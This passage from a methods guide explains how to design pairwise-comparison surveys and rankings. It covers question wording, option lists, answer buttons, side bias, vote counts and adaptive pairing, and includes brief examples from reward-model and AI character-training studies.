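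In 1997, Wedell proposed instead that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. The favourite should then win by a wider margin when people choose than when they reject. The most lopsided results from 2021 fit this. In the election problem, 91% chose the more popular candidate, but only 71% kept that candidate when they had to reject one. In the second lottery pair, the favourite's share fell from 85% to 67%. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this account in their data, and a later commentary, *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, argues for it too. But mistakes would also narrow the margin in rejections, for example if some people overlooked the word "reject" and picked the option they liked. Shafir and Cheek accept that such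 errors play a significant part.

Asking "Which is worse?" can change the order of a ranking if people look for different things when rejecting than when choosing. If they merely weigh differences less when rejecting, or make more mistakes, the scores will move closer together but stay in the same order. In the 2021 data, the majority favored the same option under both questions in all seven two-option problems. Even in the 1993 data, the majority switched only in the custody problem. So the order is most likely to change for pairs with close votes in which one option has obvious strengths and obvious weaknesses, such as a controversial proposal competing with a bland one.

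Some AI models trained on people's choices also don't score answers about the "worst" thing as the reverse of answers about the "best". Developers train these reward models on choices between two answers so that the models can score new answers automatically. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and then to the same question about the worst thing. Many words scored low for both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high for both. Replacing "best" with "greatest" made little difference.

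Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". This is partly because common words are more often positive. When Christian and colleagues allowed for this, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". These results concern how often words appear in English, not how often the things they describe happen.

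### Asking an AI model the same question in three ways

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used several wordings in a pairwise survey of AI models. They trained small language models to take on characters, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant, and used the survey to measure how the training changed each model's preferences among 144 traits. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replied to a message from a real user, and a second AI model judged which trait the reply showed. Maiya and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from 25,000 of these judgments.

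In three versions of the survey, they told the model to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", to choose the trait that "feels most like you", or to choose randomly. The first is a desirability wording. The second is descriptive and closer to a frequency wording.

The random version is a useful control. A model that followed it perfectly would pick each trait about half the time, so all 144 would get similar scores. If some traits still came out far ahead, the cause would have to be something other than a preference. For example, those traits might be easier for the model to express or for the judge to recognise. A ranking of what a model "would most like to adopt" is therefore better evidence of a preference if it differs clearly from the ranking under the random instruction.

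Maiya and colleagues used the three versions to check whether the effects of training were stable, and charted the traits that rose and fell most under each one. The charts don't directly measure how well the three rankings agree, because training could raise "gentle" and lower "arrogant" under every instruction even if the rankings had little else in common. Maiya and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on an AI judge may introduce bias, and suggest checking its judgments against those of people and other models.

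### What happens without a criterion

EloEverything is a website where visitors compare things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. The question is "Which do you rank higher?", with no indication of what "higher" means. Christian and colleagues collected the results in January 2025, when 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 comparisons among 7,530 items. The universe ranked first, gravity seventh and the Holocaust last.

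It is hard to tell what this ranking measures. The Holocaust would be near the top if users had judged historical importance, and gravity would probably not be seventh if they had judged what they enjoy. They may have judged how much worse the world would be without each thing, which would fit both ends of the list. But they may just as well have used a different criterion for each pair, judging two foods by taste and two scientists by their achievements. More votes would make the ranking more stable but would not clarify what it measures.

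The missing criterion also makes the list hard to use as a standard. Christian and colleagues compared it with the ten reward models' scores for the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the models' rankings averaged 0.29 against the users' ranking and 0.55 against one another. The models ranked the universe about 320th on average, and five ranked unconditional love first.

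Christian and colleagues suggest that models may have blind spots because they learn about value from text alone. That may be so, but part of the gap could come from the wording, since "the greatest ever" and "which do you rank higher" are different questions. The researchers also tried two other versions of the question they put to the models, but changing that question can't show what the users thought they were judging.

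### Writing and testing the instruction

The organiser should start from the decision that the ranking will inform, because each of the four questions suits a different one.

| What the organiser wants to know | Possible instruction |
|---|---|
| What people encounter most | Which happened to you more often in the past 30 days? |
| What to provide more of | Which would you rather have one extra time next year, on top of what you have now? |
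| What is best in itself | Suppose each happens to you once. Which would be better? |
| What contributes most overall | Which did more for you in the past year, counting every time it happened? |

Each instruction should settle four things:

- **The criterion.** "Better for your health" is clearer than "better". Even a single plain word can be too loose, as the argument over "healthier" in the disability weights survey showed.
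- **The time span.** Planting trees may do little for a city in the first year and a great deal over 30 years.
- **The people concerned.** A respondent without children might rank a playground low for herself and high for the neighbourhood.
- **Whether frequency counts.** If it doesn't, the instruction can tell respondents to imagine that each option happens once. If it does, the instruction should tell them to count every occasion.

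When a survey asks which of two options is better, the resulting scores don't measure amounts, unlike the points in the reunion example. An organiser therefore can't calculate an option's total value by multiplying its score by how often it happens. The organiser has to ask about the total directly, or use ratio questions to find out how much each occasion is worth.

Next, the organiser should try the instruction on a few people and ask them to explain their choices aloud, because votes alone don't reveal what people imagine when they compare the options. In open-ended interviews for *Seriousness of Crime* (Blum-West, 1985), 50 heads of households discussed ten briefly described crimes. They imagined many details that weren't in the descriptions, including some about the offender and the victim, and often pictured the worst possible case.

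The trial should include some pairs for which different readings of the question give different answers, such as the reunion and the coffee. If respondents explain a choice with "because it happens every day" when the organiser wanted them to ignore frequency, the instruction needs rewriting. Pairs in which one option is both better and more common can't reveal this problem, because every reading leads to the same choice.

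If two wordings still seem reasonable, the organiser can assign each one to a random half of the respondents and compare the results. Both halves should answer during the same period, so that the effect of news or a change in who visits the website isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. With 60 votes on a pair under each wording, the vote shares can differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance alone, and in a long list a few pairs will differ by more.

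A comparison of whole rankings also needs a baseline, because even two groups who answer the same question won't produce identical rankings. One way to get a baseline is to divide the respondents randomly into four equal groups, two for each wording. Suppose the rankings from groups with the same wording correlate at 0.90. If groups with different wordings correlate at 0.88, the choice of wording hardly matters. If they correlate at 0.60, the two wordings measure different things. The organiser should then use the ranking that fits the decision, or publish both, each under its own question. Pooling the votes would again produce the blended ranking in which dinner came first.

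## Preparing the options and the answers people may give

A pairwise survey can rank only the options on its list. Ordinary questionnaires often have a box for "other", but pairwise surveys usually don't. Respondents who would have named something else still have to choose between the two options shown, and the researcher can't tell from their votes that anything is missing.

### What a fixed list hides

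In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group could choose from five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Almost everyone in that group chose one of the five. But Salganik and Levy report that when another group answered in their own words, nearly 60% of the answers weren't on the list.

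Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar test after the 2008 US presidential election. When the economy was one of five issues listed, 58% of people chose it as the issue that mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when they weren't given a list. Only 8% of people who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it. So people rarely object to a missing option, and a high score doesn't show that they would have named the winning option unprompted.

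One remedy is to ask the question as an open question first and build the list from the answers. In *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, the researchers drew their 91 characteristics from group interviews. They made 320 practice comparisons, reworded unclear items, tried the survey on 11 lecturers and vets, and added a dictionary of terms. They removed no characteristics at that stage because they didn't want to overrule the people they had interviewed. Six experienced educators later rated how relevant each characteristic was, and 17 of the 91 fell short of the usual standard.

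### Letting respondents add options

In a wiki survey, people can add options to the list while voting is under way. Besides New York's survey, Salganik and Levy studied one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. The OECD asked for "the most important action we need to take in education today". Each organiser started its list with some ideas of its own, called seeds.

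| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 October 2010 to 30 January 2011 | 15 September to 15 October 2010 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas contributed | 464 | 534 |
| Contributed ideas approved | 244 | 231 |
| Ideas in the final ranking | 269 | 285 |
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses, including "I can't decide" | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Contributed ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

The OECD withdrew six of its seed ideas during the survey. In New York, people wrote some of the contributed ideas on paper at community meetings. The Mayor's Office uploaded these in bulk and did not record which ones they were.

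Most of the top ideas were therefore ones the organisers hadn't listed, but contributed ideas made up 91% of New York's final list and 81% of the OECD's. If seeds and contributions had been equally good, about nine of New York's top ten ideas and eight of the OECD's would have been contributions. A seed was actually about twice as likely as an approved contribution to reach the top ten, and Salganik and Levy found that contributions had a lower average score than seeds.

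Contributions were well represented among the highest scores because there were so many of them and because their scores varied more. In an invented example, 25 seeds have an average score of 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and 244 contributions have an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, we would expect about 12 contributions to score above 75, but fewer than one seed. With only 25 contributions, we would expect about one above 75. With 244 contributions that varied as little as the seeds, we would expect one or two.

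An organiser looking for a few excellent ideas should therefore accept odd ones, since the bad ones will lose. However, accepting more ideas leaves fewer votes for each. The 26,604 votes used in New York's analysis gave each of the 269 ideas about 200 comparisons on average, but would have given the 25 seeds alone about 2,100 each. With fewer votes, an idea is more likely to score well by luck. This risk is highest for newer ideas, which is why All Our Ideas is more likely to show pairs with few votes.

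People who vote early also never see ideas that arrive later. Salganik and Levy's model estimates their opinions of these ideas from the opinions of later respondents, but these estimates are inaccurate if the later respondents have different tastes. Closing the list to new ideas well before voting ends reduces this problem.

Somebody also has to approve the contributed ideas. New York rejected 220 and the OECD 303, as inappropriate or duplicates. Two versions of a popular idea can take two of the top ten places, although they don't split the vote as they would in an election where everyone has one vote. Adding an option can also sometimes reverse the order of two others. The organiser should publish the rule for rejecting ideas, because whoever approves them can also keep out a likely winner.

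### Wording the options

New York's top idea was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". (Fracking is a way of drilling for oil and gas.) An official told Salganik and Levy that the office would have written "protect the watershed" instead. We can't tell from the votes whether respondents chose the idea because they feared fracking, because they wanted clean water, or because a specific threat is easier to picture than a general aim.

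Options should be about equally specific, because a more specific phrase can change the result. In a January 2002 poll, Pew Research Center asked half the sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. The other half chose between domestic policy and "the war on terrorism", and the war on terrorism won by 52% to 33%. If a list included all three, "the war on terrorism" might come first and "foreign policy" last, although the war on terrorism is largely a part of foreign policy.

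The fracking idea also bundles a goal with a means. Someone who wants clean water but has no objection to fracking can't express that with a vote. If people could reasonably want one part without the other, the organiser should split the option in two.

Another high-scoring idea in New York was to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they don't idle in port. It included the claim that this would cut emissions by the equivalent of 12,000 cars per ship. Most options don't come with an argument in their favour, so this one may have had an unfair advantage. Mentioning a drawback can reduce support. In 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. An organiser should give benefits and drawbacks for every option or for none, and keep the options to a similar length, since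 a longer one has more room for reasons.

Following these rules, an editor might shorten the two New York ideas to "Ban fracking in the city's watershed" and "Connect docked ships to the electricity grid". But editing can also remove useful wording. One of the OECD's high-scoring contributions was "Teach to think, not to regurgitate", and OECD staff liked the phrase because they would never have written it. Organisers should edit the ideas if they are choosing policies, but leave the wording alone if they want to learn how people talk about a subject. If both matter, they can show each version to a random half of the respondents.

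### What changes when people see two options together

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, offers averaged $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades.

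The students knew what a 4.9 meant, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. Hsee argues that a quality that is hard to judge on its own gains weight when people can compare two options on it.

He tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had clearer sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%) but held 5 discs instead of 20. He also told some students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average price the students would pay, from *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

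| What students saw | Clearer sound, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preferred player depended on whether students saw one or both. With it, they preferred the clearer sound either way.

In these experiments people named prices even when they saw both options. Hsee and colleagues also describe a study of a dispute between neighbours, which more closely resembles a comparison of a pairwise survey with a rating scale. When people compared two settlements, 75% found getting $600 while the neighbour got $800 more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

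The evidence is weaker for side-by-side judgements than for separate ones. Hsee (1998) found that people valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but only when they saw one serving without the other. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three experiments from that paper with 403 people. When people saw the offers separately, they valued the smaller one more in all three experiments, with standardised differences of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76. When people saw both offers, they valued the larger one more by 0.33 in one experiment and by 0.09 in another, which is indistinguishable from zero.

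Comparison can also make a difference look more important than it will feel later. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues asked people to predict how happy they would be if they sold various numbers of books. People who compared 80 with 160, or 160 with 240, gave predictions that were further apart than those of people who each considered only one number. Differences in kind didn't produce this exaggeration, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists the replication as mixed.

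Organisers should therefore be most careful with options that contain numbers. If "plant 10,000 trees" is paired with "plant 20,000 trees", the larger number will probably win, even among people who have no idea how many trees the city needs. Stating the usual range helps people judge an unfamiliar number, and leaving out an unimportant number keeps people from basing their votes on it.

### Choosing the answer buttons

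People have many reasons for not wanting to choose. Besides a lack of knowledge, *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists mixed feelings, a neutral view with no button to express it, not understanding the question or the scale, and wanting to save effort. A single "I can't decide" button doesn't distinguish these reasons, so the organiser learns more from separate buttons.

| Answer | What it can reveal | What it costs |
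|---|---|---|
| Forced choice only | Slight preferences that people might not otherwise report | Guesses look like preferences |
| "About equal" | The respondent sees little difference | Gives people an easy way to avoid thinking |
| "It depends" | The option omits a condition that matters | Doesn't say which option is ahead |
| "I do not understand" | The wording is unclear or the option unfamiliar | Loses the vote |
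| Skip or "I can't decide" | Something is wrong, but not what | Loses the vote and helps people to manipulate the result |

The answer "It depends" is most useful in a trial, where the organiser can ask what it depends on and add the missing condition to the option. "I do not understand" is worth keeping in the main survey. In the veterinary survey, people chose it in only 0.34% of 45,050 comparisons, and one person who chose it almost half the time may account for about a sixth of those answers. The researchers dropped these answers before calculating scores. Counting them for each option would also show which options need rewriting.

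The scores depend on how the organiser treats ties. Suppose 20 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If the organiser ignores the ties, A gets 67% of the votes. If each tie counts as half a win for both options, A gets 58%. If people are forced to choose and the 30 guess at random, A also gets about 58% on average, but the guesses typically move the result by about 5 percentage points in either direction. If the 30 tend to pick the more familiar option instead, the result is biased towards that option.

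Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "no opinion" button, as Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) describe in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*. Many experienced researchers think the button relieves people who have no opinion of the pressure to invent one. Others think it tempts people who do have an opinion to avoid the effort of working it out.

The most direct evidence on two-way choices favours offering a middle answer. Wang and Krosnick analysed six telephone surveys and found that data quality suffered when questions about two alternatives left out "about equally". But people who pick a middle answer often have no opinion. Sturgis (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, used follow-up questions to find out why people had picked the midpoint of an attitude question. The vast majority were using it to avoid admitting they had no opinion,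 especially if they had said they were interested in the topic.

These findings support offering "about equal" and "I don't know enough" as separate answers. But neither study involved long series of pairs, and someone who answers 50 questions has 50 chances to pick one of these answers just to save effort. The organiser can check whether this matters by removing the "about equal" button for a random half of the trial group and seeing whether the ranking changes.

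A general skip button also lets people manipulate the results. In an earlier survey on All Our Ideas, Salganik and Levy found a respondent clicking "I can't decide" until a favourite idea came up, and then voting for it. The site now marks every vote that directly follows a skip as invalid. In New York, people skipped 3,178 times and the rule cancelled another 2,027 votes. Together, these made up 16% of all responses, compared with 12% in the OECD survey. Most of the cancelled votes were probably honest. A site could prevent the trick and lose fewer votes by limiting how many times each person can skip.

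### Left, right and careless clicking

Some people favour whichever option they read first. If option A always appears on the left, it gets those votes whatever its merits. The site should therefore randomise the positions in every comparison (left and right, or top and bottom on a phone) and record which option appeared where.

Random order spreads the bias across the options without removing it, as Pew Research Center points out. Suppose 60% of attentive people prefer A to B, but one answer in ten is a careless click on the left. A would get 64% of the votes if it always appeared on the left and 54% if it always appeared on the right. With random sides it gets 59%, which is slightly too close to an even split, but neither option gains from its position.

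To check for side bias, the organiser counts how often the left option won across all pairs. If sides are assigned at random, this should be close to half. In the veterinary survey, people chose the first option 51.6% of the time and the second 48.1%. The researchers call this strikingly close to half, but with 45,050 comparisons the gap is about seven times what chance alone would typically produce. The gap is still small, and would be the same if 3.5% of answers were automatic clicks on the first option and position had no effect on the rest.

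Even if people choose left and right equally often overall, some may always click left and others always right, so the organiser should also count each person's clicks. Someone who answers 50 randomly ordered pairs without favouring a side has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of choosing the same side more than 35 times. The organiser should decide what to do about people who exceed that number before seeing the ranking. A few pairs can also appear twice with the sides swapped. Six veterinary educators who answered repeated pairs like these gave the same answer 92% of the time, though some may have remembered their first answer.

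## Choosing which pairs to show, and how many

A list of n options makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 91 characteristics in the veterinary survey make 4,095. Doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An organiser can still leave most of them out, because a model can predict the result of a pair that nobody compared, as in Bradley's taste test. The organiser therefore needs enough votes to estimate 91 scores rather than the vote split for every one of the 4,095 pairs.

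### Connecting the options

The votes form a comparison graph, a network in which each option is a point and each pair that people have compared is a link. A model can put two options on the same scale only if a path of links joins them. If a site compares ideas about parks only with each other, and ideas about transport only with each other, scores can't be compared across the two topics, just as if they came from separate surveys. Software may still print one combined ranking, but the order of parks ideas relative to transport ideas will be arbitrary.

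Even when a path of links connects all the options, the model may have no finite best-fitting scores. Suppose the site now shows 20 mixed pairs and the park idea wins every time. Moving the two groups further apart always improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. The same happens with a single option that wins all its comparisons. If an option has won five out of five, a 90% chance of winning each time gives that record a probability of 59%. A 99% chance raises the probability to 95%, and a 99.9% chance to 99.5%, so the best-fitting score is infinite. In practice, the software stops at some large number that depends on its settings.

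The full condition, which Zermelo found for chess, is that for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. A quicker check is whether every option has at least one win and one loss. Salganik and Levy required this before estimating a score, and all 269 ideas still active at the end of the New York survey passed. But the park ideas could pass this check and still have the problem, because they can win and lose against each other.

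Failures are common when each option has few comparisons. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes an experiment in which examiners compared each of 150 school essays about 13 times. Eight essays either won every comparison or lost every one. Leaving out such options could exclude the best one, so it is better to collect more votes on them or apply a penalty, a small adjustment that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. One common penalty treats an option that won 20 comparisons out of 20 as if it had won 19.7.

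### How many votes to collect

With random pairs, the number of votes needed to compare n options grows roughly in proportion to n log n, only a little faster than n. The logarithm arises because random draws keep missing a few options. After m votes, about n × e^(−2m/n) options have yet to appear. With 91 options, one is typically still missing after 205 votes (half of n ln n). After 410 votes, the chance that any is missing is about 1%.

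Good estimates need many more votes than that. The table shows what different vote totals give for 91 options. The standard error is the typical chance error in the win share of an option that wins about half the time. It equals 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of times the option appears.

| Votes | Votes per pair | Appearances per option | Standard error of win share |
|---|---|---|---|
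| 410 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 22 | 0.11 |
| 4,095 | 1 | 90 | 0.05 |
| 45,050 | 11 | 990 | 0.016 |

With 1,000 votes, 78% of the pairs never appear. An option with a true win share of 50% could easily get anything from 29% to 71%, and one with a true share of 90% has about a one in ten chance of winning all its comparisons. That many votes may be enough to separate the best ideas from the worst, but not to pick a top ten. The veterinary survey's 45,050 comparisons reduce the standard error to 1.6 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

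Schools and exam boards have their own benchmarks because they use pairwise comparisons to mark essays and portfolios, a practice called comparative judgement. They usually report the scale separation reliability, an estimate of the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between pieces of work. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues) combined the results of 49 assessments and found that more comparisons raise reliability, but eventually many more are needed for a small improvement. A reliability of 0.70 took at least 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 37. Since each vote involves two pieces, comparing 91 pieces that often would take about 640 votes for 0.70 and 1,680 for 0.90.

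*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, analyses 101 datasets and suggests a lower figure, with about ten comparisons per piece generally being enough, according to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026). The two recommendations may be closer than they look, because Jayasinghe and colleagues' own simulations use "ten per item" to mean ten times as many comparisons as items, so that each item appears 20 times.

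Organisers of opinion surveys shouldn't rely on either figure, because reliability also depends on how much the options differ. With 1,000 votes on 91 options, reliability would be about 0.8 if the true win shares had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but less than 0.5 if the standard deviation were 10 points.

### Why the shape of the graph matters

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of votes. Suppose an organiser can collect 4,500 votes on 91 options of similar quality. Bradley-Terry scores are often given in log-odds, where a gap of 1 means the better option wins 73% of the time. The table gives the standard error of the gap between two options' scores under three designs.

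| Design | Gap measured | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each option meets only the next one on a list, 50 votes per pair | First and last option | 2.7 |
| Star: every option meets only one reference option, 50 votes per pair | Any two other options | 0.40 |
| Even: votes spread over all 4,095 pairs | Any two options | 0.28 |

In the chain, the errors of 90 separate comparisons add up between the first option and the last. The star has only short paths, but just one between any two options, and it needs twice as many votes as the even design for the same precision. The even design has many short paths between options, and their errors partly cancel out. Choosing pairs at random works almost as well.

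A graph can also have a bottleneck. If only ten votes connect the park ideas with the transport ideas, the estimated gap between the two groups has a standard error of at least 0.63, even with a million votes within each group.

### Rules for picking the next pair

The simplest rule is to choose each pair at random, with every pair equally likely. After 1,000 votes, most of the 91 options will have appeared between 13 and 31 times. To reduce this variation, the site can shuffle the list before each round and split it into neighbouring pairs, so that every option appears once per round (if the number of options is odd, one is left out). Unequal appearances, which also occur on AI leaderboards, make some scores less precise than others. When people disagree, the mix of pairs shown can also change which option wins.

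Neither plan makes up for the votes that newly added ideas have missed, so All Our Ideas uses what Salganik and Levy call a "catch up" algorithm. The probability of showing options i and j next is

p_ij = min(w_ij / c₁, τ) / c₂, with w_ij = 1 / (n_ij + 1)^α

where n_ij is the number of votes the pair already has. The site sets α to 1, so a pair with no votes has a weight of 1 and a pair with nine votes has a weight of 0.1. Dividing by c₁, the sum of all the weights, turns them into shares. The site then cuts any share above τ, set at 5%, so that respondents don't keep seeing the same pair, and divides by c₂ to make the probabilities add up to 1.

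For example, suppose ten ideas have had 19 votes on each of their 45 pairs, and someone adds an eleventh idea. The new idea would appear in 18% of the next pairs under uniform random sampling, but it appears in 73% under the catch-up rule. Each of its ten pairs has a probability of 7.3%, which is above the limit because the rule's last step scales all the probabilities up again. With hundreds of ideas, the limit rarely matters. Salganik and Levy chose both settings as a first attempt and leave open which values are best.

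The catch-up rule uses only the number of votes, while an adaptive plan also uses their results to favour close pairs, which provide the most information. If one option wins with probability p, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), so a pair that splits 90 to 10 provides only 36% as much as an evenly matched pair.

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early system of this kind, which a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed for marking design portfolios:

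1. In the first round, the software paired portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. After that, it estimated a score for each portfolio after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart in log-odds, so that one portfolio had odds of about 2 to 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, pairs in which one option has about a two-thirds chance of winning provide about 90% of the information of an even match, and they are easier to judge. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

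Other adaptive plans directly calculate the information expected from each pair. The software keeps a range of plausible scores for each option. For every possible pair, it calculates how much each result would narrow those ranges or change the ranking, weights the two effects by the probabilities of the results, and shows the pair with the largest expected gain.

Salganik and Levy point out that respondents may not enjoy the statistically most informative pairs, and may leave sooner. A plan that favors those pairs may therefore collect less information from each person, even if it gets more from each answer.

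### Tests of adaptive plans

In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds, in which 10% to 40% of the answers were accidentally reversed. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse. Hybrid-MST, which chooses pairs to maximise expected information, generally gave the most accurate scores. Sort-MST, which Webb and Picinali designed, gave the most accurate rankings. It pairs sounds with similar Elo ratings, but chooses each round's pairs so that together they link all the sounds.

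When the sounds were hard to tell apart and many answers were wrong, simpler plans that pair sounds with similar scores could beat Hybrid-MST. Webb and Picinali suggest that noisy answers make Hybrid-MST worse at predicting which pair will be informative. Their simulations ran for up to an average of 15 votes per pair, or 7,440 votes for 32 sounds, whereas a survey with a long list may average less than one vote per pair.

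Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated smaller budgets, with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 times as many comparisons as items. At low and moderate noise, showing the pair whose result was most uncertain worked best. At the highest noise level, it was better to show the pair expected to separate the scores most. In a test with 15 items, the first method showed only 49% of the pairs and the second 66%, but both still recovered the ranking well. Low coverage matters because the proof that the model finds the right ranking assumes that every pair keeps coming up. Picking the pair at random one time in five raised coverage to 72% and 81%, respectively, with little effect on accuracy.

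Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some of the answers with coin tosses, to simulate inattentive judges. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, the typical ranking had about two of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, whether all the answers were genuine or only 70%. At the highest noise level, about four pairs were in the wrong order even without coin tosses. They suggest that mixing in random answers could save money on human judges. But coin tosses contain no information, so an organiser who can afford only 70 genuine answers should use just those 70.

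Careless answers do more harm when votes are scarce. If a share c of the answers are random, the organiser needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many votes to separate two close options, or about twice as many when c is 30%. A reversed answer does as much harm as two random ones, because a random answer is right half the time. The 40% error rate in Webb and Picinali's hardest test therefore has the same effect as 80% random answers, and requires 25 times as many votes.

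### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive pairing can make a ranking look much more reliable than it is. Suppose judges toss a coin for every answer, and an essay wins its first three comparisons by luck. Under random pairing, it is then compared with average essays, loses half the time, and its score moves back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, it is compared with other lucky winners. It still loses half the time, but losing to a highly rated essay lowers its score only a little. Unlucky essays stay at the bottom in the same way, so the scores spread out even though the essays don't differ.

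Reliability is usually calculated by subtracting the average squared error of the scores from their variance, then dividing the result by the variance. In the 2009 portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. But if the pairing plan has exaggerated the spread of the scores, the formula counts the extra spread as real differences. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from purely random data.

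Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations didn't represent real judging. Bramley and a colleague then ran the experiment with 150 English essays described above. One group of examiners compared the essays adaptively, and a different group compared random pairs. The adaptive plan gave a reliability of 0.97. The researchers also had the first group compare 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing, and used the results to correct for the stretching. The correction reduced the adaptive plan's reliability to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the random pairs. The adaptive plan may still have been more efficient, but the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with other measures of the pupils' work.

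Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the essay data with several penalties. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores in log-odds. The last column combines all the comparisons and is the best guide to the true spread.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | Not finite | 1.52 |
| Standard penalty (0.3 of a win) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
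| Pairwise penalty, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Pairwise penalty, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The adaptive scores fitted without a penalty imply that an essay one standard deviation above another would win 99% of the time, compared with 82% for the combined scores. The standard penalty, which adjusts an option's total number of wins, corrected little of this gap. The pairwise penalty, which gives every option a tiny fraction of a win and a loss against each of the others, worked much better. But its best setting for the adaptive data shrank the scores from random pairs too much.

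Hamilton and Tawn also propose simulating the whole survey repeatedly, including its pairing plan, to measure the bias and subtract it. In their simulations, this removed most of the bias. They couldn't use it on the essays because they didn't have the details of the pairing algorithm, so an organiser who uses an adaptive plan should keep the pairing code.

The method's defenders accepted part of the criticism. Kimbell recounts that Digital Assess, the company that ran the portfolio software, had two teams judge the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The reliability was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, much closer to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

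In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated the problem for the company and recommended pairing portfolios at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart in log-odds instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the reliability figure until every portfolio had gone through 15 rounds with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger one. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

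The information formula supports his doubt. A pair whose scores are 1.5 apart provides about 60% of the maximum information. If the portfolios' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs already provide about 50% on average. A pair 2.5 apart provides only 28%, which is worse than choosing at random. Adaptive pairing has a large advantage only if the scores are spread much more widely. With a standard deviation of 6.6, the figure Rangel-Smith and Lynch used for expert judges, random pairs provide only about 17%.

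Random or catch-up pairing is therefore safer for a public survey, where votes are easy to collect and people disagree. An adaptive plan makes more sense when each comparison takes an expert several minutes and the options differ widely in quality.

### How many pairs to give each person

An organiser could get 1,000 votes from two people who answer 500 pairs each, or from 100 people who answer ten each. With 91 options, each option appears about 22 times either way, but in the first case the ranking reflects only two people's opinions. If recruiting is easy, adding people is better than asking each person for more answers.

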